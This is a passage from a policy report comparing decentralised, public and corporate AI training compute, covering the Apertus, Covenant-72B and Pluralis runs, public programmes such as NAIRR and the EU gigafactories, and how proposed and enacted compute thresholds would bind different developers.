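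Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long, and looked at three sources of hardware to judge how far it might go:

- **Idle AI chips.** The largest data centre held less than 2% of the world's AI compute. Many of the chips elsewhere may stand idle for long periods, but their owners would have to agree to lend them.
- **Volunteers.** Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Sustained for 100 days, that would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
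- **Paid contributors.** The machines that maintain Bitcoin, and earn coins for doing so, represent about $30 billion of infrastructure. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

From the last two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that fast growth might continue for three to six years. It concludes that they are unlikely to match frontier runs this decade. They might still produce open models that don't trail too far behind, as better chips and methods make each level of performance cheaper to reach. Training on these networks would also be harder for a regulator to find.

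The 2026 runs have fallen short of the earlier growth rate of twentyfold a year. The largest decentralised runs of 2025 used up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so growth at that rate would mean runs of more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about a twenty-fifth of that amount.

During Pluralis's training run, 612 would-be contributors asked to join, but the system never admitted 404 of them, mainly because it took only about 60 machines at a time. Even if all 612 had joined with similar equipment, their machines would have equalled perhaps a few hundred H100s, while a single data centre can hold hundreds of thousands.

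One wealthy donor can provide more compute than these communities have pooled. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model being trained on chips donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife. The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens. By the same standard estimate, that requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B and 80 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training records as it goes, so outsiders can study and contribute to the work, but it may need another donation for its next run of that size.

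The start-ups building these systems are more hopeful. Avraham and colleagues, all at Pluralis, argue that larger models suit their method better. Making each layer twice as wide doubles the data passing between stages but quadruples the calculation within each stage, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI makes the same point about earlier research, and the argument is sound but incomplete. Very large models also need more stages, which adds delays, and putting too many machines on one stage lets its copies drift apart. For that reason, Pluralis chose not to add machines to its slowest stage.

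*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) makes the political case most directly: "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." The authors' company, Spheroid Labs, wants machines to train separate blocks of a model without passing corrections through the whole model. Each block learns to recover the correct text from a version with a different amount of random noise added. After training, the blocks run in sequence, from the noisiest version to the cleanest. Each participant needs only enough memory for one block.

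On a small collection of Wikipedia text, Toth and Oprisa's BlockTrain method had a prediction error of 1.36 when run on a single chip, compared with about 1.32 for a conventional model. In simulations of an unreliable network, it matched synchronised training when 86% of updates arrived in time, but results got much worse below about 60%. Tests over the public internet were short and ended with a higher error of 1.81. BlockTrain is an interesting idea, but these early results don't yet show that people can train a useful language model this way.

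Both companies would benefit if customers and investors believed that decentralised training will succeed. Their measurements are still useful, particularly those from Pluralis's public run. Their forecasts about the frontier deserve more caution, because neither has come near that scale.

### Who controls a decentralised run?

A company was in charge of INTELLECT-1 and of each of the two later runs. Pluralis advertised its run as open to anyone who met the requirements, but it chose the model's design and training text. Its software controlled which machines could join, assigned each one to a stage, and could shut a machine out by not renewing its credentials. Only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages. The company supplied all the hardware for the first and last stages, which made up 30% of the pooled computing power, and some of the hardware for the stages between. Avraham and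 colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say their goal is a system without central coordination.

Much of this was done for practical reasons. A contributor who left while an average was being computed would have spoiled it for everyone, and a malicious one could have damaged the model. To guard against malicious contributors, Covenant AI used a validator, a program that tested whether each participant's update improved the model on a small sample of text. It also checked that participants had trained on their assigned text, and rejected those who seemed to be copying. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, and none needed Covenant AI's approval in advance.

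Such a system lets strangers cooperate without trusting one another, but someone still has to write the scoring rule. Covenant AI also selected the training text and changed the training settings partway through. Participants could earn money by supplying chips but had no say in what the model was for.

The money came from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays projects and their contributors in a cryptocurrency called TAO. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, a few weeks after the model's release. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of cutting off payments to the company's projects and selling its coins to pressure it. Dare also claimed that Steeves in effect controlled all three people who jointly controlled upgrades to the network.

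Steeves denied most of this. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to suspend payments and had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He accepted that the sale had affected their payments, as any holder's sale would, and that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades.

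Outsiders can't easily settle who was right, and both men had money at stake. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant AI sold about $10.2 million of TAO as it left. Even by Steeves's account, payments depend on what people buy and sell, so the largest holders have the most influence. Such a network may attract far more hardware than volunteers would provide, as Bitcoin did, while giving wealthy investors more say than the people who will use the model.

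Ownership of the weights matters most after a training run ends. Covenant-72B is an open-weight model, so its users could keep using it despite the dispute with Bittensor.

Pluralis instead wants to prevent any participant from holding the complete weights, so that people have to use the model through the network and contributors can share the income. That income might pay for larger runs, but users would depend on whoever governs the network, much as customers depend on a company. In the 2026 run, no outside contributor held the whole model, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of their parameters, so it could presumably have assembled the complete model.

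Participants also rely on companies outside the project. In Covenant-72B, they exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and the project's hardware standard was a recent Nvidia chip. Even a project with no owner could stop if one of these suppliers withdrew, whether by choice or on a government's orders.

### What large companies gain from the same methods

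*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists large corporations, as well as academics and start-ups, as developers of distributed training. Google invented DiLoCo and continues to improve it. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, groups of chips train independently and send updates to a central program, which can proceed without waiting for slow or broken groups. The resulting models matched conventionally trained ones at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for Google's conventional method. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

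Companies with enough money can also avoid the bandwidth problem that volunteers must work around. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a plan for 23 data centres across the eastern United States, each near a power station with spare capacity. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a run 100 times larger than Grok 4's in about 100 days. Some 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would let them average their gradients after every step, as in ordinary training. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get them, because these are simpler to run.

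Google's method may reduce the amount of idle hardware available to decentralised projects. In one experiment, a training run used extra chips whenever they were available, up to three times the number it started with, and finished in 62% of the normal time with no loss of quality. Owners who can use their spare or older chips this way have less reason to lend them to others.

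## What have governments and public institutions built with public computing power?

Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. It is almost the same size as Covenant-72B, the largest known model trained on pooled computers, but its developers trained it on a single publicly funded supercomputer, using about fourteen times as much compute. Few governments have built a model on this scale. Most public programmes instead give researchers computing time, and the largest, in Europe, is still a plan.

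### Why a government might provide AI itself

A public option is a service that the state offers alongside private ones and that nobody has to use. A public library, for example, serves people who can't afford books, and anyone can still buy their own. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, lists public options among several remedies for an industry in which a few firms dominate chip production. The others include industrial policy and the kind of law that governs utilities.

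The Public AI Network (2024) made an early case for a public option in a white paper for an event at the Library of Congress. GovFresh's *Public AI* lists the paper's three conditions: free or at-cost access for everyone, public oversight, and funding that keeps the service public permanently. The third condition would rule out a project that starts with public money and later becomes a private company.

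The market fails to serve people with little money or to meet needs that few customers have. A university group may be unable to afford to rent the chips for an experiment, and no company earns much from a model that writes good Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages.

A public service can also act as a benchmark that regulators can use to learn what such a service costs to provide. Customers can switch to a state-funded model if it is cheaper than a private one or has better terms, and scientists can examine it without a company's permission. Companies answer to their owners, but citizens who dislike how a public model behaves can complain to the politicians they elect.

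The most detailed European proposal is the *Public AI White Paper* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It recommends that governments provide computing infrastructure, strengthen fully open models and invest in skilled staff. The foundation's *Public AI as a democratic countermodel to private dominance* adds that open projects should have guaranteed access to the hardware, and that governments should treat good datasets as public goods. A public project that had chips but lacked data or engineers would still depend on companies for them.

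Governments usually build infrastructure where private companies have left a gap, but public AI would duplicate a system that already exists. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) compares this to building a second railway network instead of subsidising branch lines. Regulation might be cheaper. Goodman's *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) proposes that the owners of large computing fleets should have to serve all customers without discrimination, as American law has long required of some other networks. Such a rule would help a start-up that rents its chips from a rival, but not a researcher who can't pay the market price, and it wouldn't show anyone what data went into a model.

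### How Switzerland built Apertus

The technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The centre's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the largest training run used up to 4,096 of these chips, more than a third of the total.

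The run took about 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, could have supplied that in roughly three and a half hours. The run used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is a third of the estimate for GPT-4, about a seventieth of the estimate for Grok 4, and below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

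CSCS committed more than 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and related models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU hour, that would be worth about $30 million. Those hours are also about a tenth of what Alps could supply in a year, so the project left less for other scientists. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges some debate about this.

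The developers trained two versions of Apertus, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. The later training for conversation covered only 149 languages, so Apertus probably can't converse well in many of the languages in its original training text.

The Apertus team was unusually careful about data. Website owners can ask AI companies not to collect their pages by putting a notice in a file called robots.txt. The team gathered these notices in January 2025 and applied them even to copies of the web made in earlier years, before many owners had objected. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text. The training process skipped some of the words in each passage when correcting the model's predictions, which made whole passages harder to memorise. The model rarely reproduced texts word for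 word, even those that appeared 128 times in its training data.

Besides the weights, the team published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and scripts for rebuilding the training data. Researchers can therefore check whether the data included a particular text and study how the model changed during training.

The next table compares Apertus with OLMo 2, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and with open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. All the models are versions trained for conversation. The scores are percentages from tests that Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran.

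| Test | Apertus (70 billion) | OLMo 2 (32 billion) | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Qwen2.5 (72 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
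| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus trailed both company models on all five tests, including the one its developers wrote about Switzerland. It did better against other fully open models, especially on regional knowledge. Before conversation training, it also had the best score of any model tested on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense.

Apertus used fourteen times as much compute as Covenant-72B but did not get better results in English. Before conversation training, Apertus scored 65.2% on MMLU and Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, though different teams ran the tests, so the small gap means little. Some of Apertus's compute went to other languages, and the restrictions on its data may also have hurt its results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say it is weak in mathematics and programming partly because, unlike most of the other models, it was not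 trained with reinforcement learning.

### What people have used it for

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times or never run it. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 organisations or projects using Apertus and more than 100 modified versions.

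The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't freely send them to an outside company. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model in its own newsroom. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Bajour's journalists use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements.

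Other users have been less satisfied. Liip, a Zurich agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city, had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026. It did test version 1.5, which was released in July after training on 2 trillion more tokens, follows instructions better and can read images. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* (2026) compares this version with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

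One person asked both chatbots the same 20 questions, and an automated system marked each answer from 1 to 6. Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15, and they got equal marks on 12 questions. Apertus was clearly worse at keeping to the official documents it had been given, scoring 0.61 out of 1 against Luna's 0.80. When asked for the mayor's name, Apertus said the documents didn't contain it.

The model didn't cause all of this. The Apertus chatbot used a different search tool, which sometimes retrieved outdated pages. It also received half as much text with each question, because Apertus cost about four times as much per token as Luna and Liip wanted to keep the cost per question similar.

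That price limits the benchmark argument, because a public model that costs four times as much puts no pressure on OpenAI's prices. It can still put pressure on companies in other ways, since they can no longer easily claim that a useful model of this size can't be trained while respecting website owners' wishes.

### Public programmes next to a private fleet

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers, teachers and students access to computing, data and models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with other public bodies and more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that a pilot began in January 2024 and had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. The NSF then awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre led by the San Diego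 Supercomputer Center.

That money pays for coordination, not chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Partners supply the computing time, so NAIRR has no single fleet to measure. But if each of the 900 teams had constant use of a server with eight H100s, together they would be using 7,200 chips, equivalent to 0.4% of OpenAI's fleet.

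A separate NSF programme will spend $100 million on regional AI infrastructure, initially at ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). In November 2026, Xinhua reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had described plans for seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, in Europe, costing about €30 billion.

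The table converts these budgets into chips at roughly $26,000 per H100-equivalent, treating a euro as a dollar. This price is derived from Epoch AI's estimate that $30 billion of AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Such a run would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if it lasted 100 days and the chips reached 30% of their peak speed. The table overstates how many chips the two planned programmes would have, because their budgets must also pay for other things.

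| Programme | Budget | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's 1.74 million | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | Over 10 million GPU hours for Apertus and related models | 10,752 | 10,752 ÷ 1.74 million = 0.6% | Running |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | At most about 3,800 | 3,800 ÷ 1.74 million = 0.2% | Announced in August |
| CalCompute, California | Needs money from the legislature | None | 0% | Planning report due by January 2027 |
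| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | At most about 1.2 million | 1.2 ÷ 1.74 = about 70% | Planned |

Only the European plan approaches the size of a leading company's fleet. But it would be divided among seven sites, each with at most a tenth of the computing power OpenAI had in December 2025, and OpenAI will have more by the time the sites open. The whole European budget would pay for Anthropic's rental contract with xAI, at up to $15 billion a year, for little more than two years.

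California has a law to create CalCompute, a public cloud for research and "equitable innovation", but has not built it. The cloud would preferably be housed within the University of California. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for it, the scheme takes effect only once the legislature provides money. The coalition was still asking for that money in May 2026.

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapted Apertus and several other existing models to work in Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. Leslie Teo, who works there, told Ibrahim that they chose Apertus because researchers can find out exactly what data it was trained on. Adapting a model takes far less compute than training one, so a small country can serve its own languages without a machine like Alps, as long as others keep releasing models worth adapting.

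Countries could also share the work of training a model. In a federated project, several institutions contribute to one model while each keeps control of its own machines or data. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, is attempting this with Project Tapestry. In September, the Swiss developers held a meeting of open-source model builders on "blueprints for global collaboration", according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website. A federation of public supercomputers would find cooperation easier than the volunteers on home connections, because its machines are reliable and its members know each other. Its members would still have to agree on who chooses the data and who decides when the model is ready.

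### Is an older model good enough?

The Decentralization Research Center concluded in October 2026 that alternatives to concentrated AI do not depend on matching frontier AI. The Bertelsmann white paper sets a more demanding goal of at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the leading private systems. A press release on Pressat warns that without such a model, public bodies will remain limited in what they can do.

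Apertus is a fair test of this disagreement because it is well behind the best American models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind them at release.

Many public services don't need the newest model. A letter from the migration office needs an accurate translation, and an older model can still provide one after OpenAI releases a better model. Older models can also still search parliamentary records or answer routine questions about rubbish collection. An older model may even suit some work better. A hospital or newsroom may accept slightly weaker answers in return for keeping its documents on its own machines, and a scientist studying how training data affects a model needs to know what the data was. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a fully open framework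 for building medical models.

Minority languages are another good use of public computing power, because the alternative may be a leading model with little training in them. *Lia Rumantscha*, a German-language article from October 2026, reports that Apertus has become much better at Romansh. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers says its own translation system contributed to the improvement.

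Apertus isn't yet good enough for other services. A chatbot that tells people about taxes or permits has to keep to the official rules, and this was Apertus's weakest point in Liip's test. Damiano Binaghi, also of Artificialy, says Apertus still lags behind other open-weight models at tasks that require a series of independent actions, such as booking a flight. Future public models may not have these problems, and if one can answer tax questions reliably, it won't matter that a company's model could do so two years earlier.

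Waiting to build a public model doesn't help when an opponent already has a newer one. A public agency that defends hospital computers against hackers needs tools about as good as the hackers' own. A regulator that wants to understand the risks of the newest models can't learn much from an older model that lacks their abilities. A public model two years behind won't draw many programmers away from Anthropic's or OpenAI's products, so it does little to reduce the revenue that pays for those companies' next data centres.

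Apertus does offer some protection against being cut off. If a ministry lost access to its usual supplier, it could use Apertus to translate documents and answer letters while it looked for another. It would lose whatever more complicated work it had handed to the supplier's agents, and the amount of such work is likely to grow.

The Decentralization Research Center is therefore right about a large share of everyday public services, but its claim doesn't extend to security, oversight of the leading companies or competition with them. Bertelsmann's goal is closer to what governments would need for those purposes, and it is much more expensive. Training one model on every chip in Alps for 100 days at 30% of peak speed would use about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is somewhat more than was used to train GPT-4 but only about an eighteenth of what was used for Grok 4.

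Governments could also start from existing company models. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 both outperform Apertus, and a public body can run either on its own hardware. This would be the cheapest way to provide many services, and the state would depend on companies only for future releases. Building its own open model makes more sense when a government needs to know what data the model was trained on or wants to keep the skill of training models. Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* recommends that public bodies choose where to use AI based on identified needs, which would help them decide between the two approaches.

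### Suppliers, delays and political control

A public model can give users an alternative to OpenAI and still depend on Nvidia. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and the Apertus training code builds on Nvidia software. The Swiss engineers had to switch off a feature to work around a fault in Nvidia's driver that made the chips' performance unpredictable, and they needed a driver update to fully solve a separate memory problem. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a commentary on a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper with the same title, Lockwood argues that the public sector can't build its own version of everything the AI industry has made, and that industry and government have long relied on each other's work.

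He is right about chips, which no country makes alone. But a public body can gain some independence without replacing the whole industry. Switzerland owns Alps, so no cloud company can raise the rent or end the contract. If Nvidia stopped selling to Switzerland, Apertus would keep working, but the country couldn't expand or replace Alps.

Renting computing power would leave a public programme more exposed to the companies that supply it. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NAIRR's private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Their contributions have let researchers do work they couldn't otherwise afford, but also introduce those researchers to the companies' products, and a partner could withdraw if the research became embarrassing. To avoid this, California's law requires CalCompute to include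 a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", according to Counsel Stack. Even then, much of the money would go to chip suppliers.

Governments have also been slow to set up these programmes. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run the NAIRR operations centre in September 2025, with full proposals due the following February, and the award came in September 2026. In California, officials can't appoint the 14-member consortium that is meant to plan CalCompute until the legislature provides money. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed none as filed.

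A year's delay matters more for AI than for a bridge, because the hardware a government specified at the start may be out of date when it arrives. Public investment is also growing more slowly than both the number of researchers who need computing and the price of the hardware, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*. The Apertus team avoided much of the delay because it could use Alps, which already existed, without a new procurement. Making the model public let others move quickly too, and Liip had version 1.5 running in its chatbot a day after that version was released.

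Political control is harder to avoid, since a government that pays for AI can decide what it is for. According to Bruch, the NAIRR operations centre fits in with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A later administration could favour other subjects or end the funding. A government might also want its model to give flattering answers about the government's record. If the model were fully open, outsiders would be more likely to notice, and they could keep using an earlier version or train the model further themselves.

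The same openness means the state can't recall its model if people misuse it. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model will help with things like cybercrime and weapons, Apertus gave harmful responses 31.9% of the time, a higher rate than most fully open models but lower than Llama 3.3's 38.8%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to train Apertus to resist determined attempts to get around its safeguards, because anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards. They expect organisations that offer Apertus to the public to add their own protections.

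Swiss citizens have little direct influence over any of this. Researchers at the two universities lead the project, and the ETH Board, which supervises the universities, helps fund it. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the developers will receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant made by the Swiss company Proton. That should help them improve the model's answers, but it doesn't give the public a say in how much of Alps the next version uses.

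## Which developers would each kind of limit bind?

Training Apertus took about two thirds of the compute at which European Union law imposes extra duties, and nearly seven times the maximum that one proposed treaty would allow anyone. The treaty would allow another training run the size of Covenant-72B's, but only with official approval.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Companies often keep their training compute private, but outsiders can estimate it from two numbers that are more often public:

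C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, because the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

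For the larger version of Apertus, N is 70 billion and D is 15 trillion, so C is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers' figure is about 7% higher, partly because the formula omits the computation used to compare the words in a passage with one another.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as Apertus, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters.

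The table puts models and rules on one scale.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Rule that applies above this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | | Proposed treaty: approval and monitoring |
| 3.1 × 10^22 | Pluralis-8B | |
| 6 × 10^22 | INTELLECT-1 | |
| 4.8 × 10^23 | Covenant-72B | |
| 10^24 | | Proposed treaty: ban |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | Marin's current run, when complete | |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | |
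| 6.7 × 10^24 | Apertus | |
| 10^25 | | EU AI Act: safety duties |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | |
| 10^26 | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | California's SB 53: transparency duties |
| About 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | |
| 10^27 | | Aguirre's proposed cap |

It is hardest to tell whether a compute limit would bind the developers of the newest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cited Anthropic's statement that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that this included post-training. Another forum member replied that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

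David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a figure ten times higher, associating leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's statement is better evidence about Anthropic, because the company has the records and Sacks gave a round number while arguing about regulation. Other companies may still have trained models that large.

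The cost of a training run helps show which developers could reach each limit. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 30% of its peak speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $28,000, which many university departments could afford. The cost rises in proportion to the compute, to $2.8 million at 10^24 FLOP, $28 million at 10^25 and $2.8 billion at 10^27.

### What is law and what is only proposed

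The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which triggers the extra duties. No community or public model in the table reaches that threshold. A successor to Apertus would reach it with about 50% more compute. If its developers offered it in the EU, they would have to do the same kinds of risk assessment and incident reporting as OpenAI.

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A university with less revenue than that would therefore have lighter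 duties than Google, even if it trained a model above the threshold. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

A proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, would go further and ban large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty led by the United States and China with three main limits on hardware and training:

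- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

The hardware limit supports the other two. With 16 H100s running at 30% of peak speed, a developer could reach the approval rule's threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 24 days, but would need more than six years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

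This treaty would bind many people outside the leading companies. All three pooled runs in the table would have needed approval, and the treaty would have banned Apertus and Marin. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so Covenant-72B participants, who were each expected to provide eight B200s, would have had to move them into a monitored facility. Pluralis's contributors, most of whom used consumer or workstation cards, could have kept their machines at home.

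Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They would let people keep using existing models, so a company could go on selling a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, while a newcomer could use only a hundredth of that amount to train a competitor.

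Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposes much higher caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would prohibit training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP or running one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. These caps would affect only the richest developers. None of the models in the table used more than 10^27 FLOP, and even if the companies' next models do, a community project is unlikely to come close for years.

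In early December 2026, the US Congress had three serious AI proposals before it, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What it would add | Could it restrict compute? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
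| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not directly, though a developer may not want to train a model it can't release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, binding safety standards and liability for harm to third parties | Yes, if the regulator chose to |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could require companies to accept bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is obviously such an input, so officials could impose a compute cap, and choose its level and design, without a further vote in Congress. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as covering "frontier labs" but gives no compute threshold. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

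Sacks objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories. His objection is reasonable for companies between that threshold and the frontier, since a firm with more revenue can more easily bear a fixed legal cost. But even these smaller developers can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. The threshold would not bind volunteer projects or, for now, Apertus.

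### Five limits applied to three developers

Suppose a leading company has 1,000 units of compute, a mid-sized firm has 50, and a community project has 5. The two companies use industrial hardware in data centres, and the community project uses consumer hardware at home. The table shows how much compute each could use under five rules. The numbers are invented, but the gaps between real developers can be much larger.

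| Rule | Leader | Mid-sized firm | Community | Leader to firm | Leader to community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 20 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Duties above 100 units | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 20 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Cap of 100 for everyone | 100 | 50 | 5 | 2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 90% cut for everyone | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 99% cut on industrial hardware only | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
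| Limit of 10, with a licence for the leader to exceed it | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The cap and the 90% cut both leave the leader with 100 units. The cut is stricter overall, because it leaves 105.5 units in use and the cap leaves 155. But the cap reduces the leader's relative advantage over the others by nine tenths, while the cut leaves it unchanged.

The licence rule has the lowest limit in the table, at ten units, but it removes less than 4% of the total, all of it from the mid-sized firm. Because the leader holds the licence, it ends up further ahead of its nearest competitor than it was with no rule. The regulator determines which firm leads by choosing who gets the licence. If it chose the mid-sized firm instead, the current leader would fall to 10 units and the mid-sized firm would be ahead with 50.

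Only the cut on industrial hardware brings the community close to the leader. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested a temporary pause along these lines. The mid-sized firm does badly under this cut, as would many public projects. Alps, an industrial machine, would have about 108 chips after a 99% cut, and repeating the Apertus run on all of them would take more than six years. Covenant-72B also used data-centre chips. An exemption for consumer hardware would protect projects like Pluralis's, but not most of the larger public and community models built so far.

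Developers would also adapt to the limits. A leader limited to 100 units might divide itself into ten companies with 100 units each, unless the rule counted affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. Under the cut, it might buy consumer graphics cards. Community projects could instead break a limit by pooling their compute. Three projects with 5 units each are all below a limit of 10, but their joint run would exceed it if the rule applied to the run rather than to each owner.

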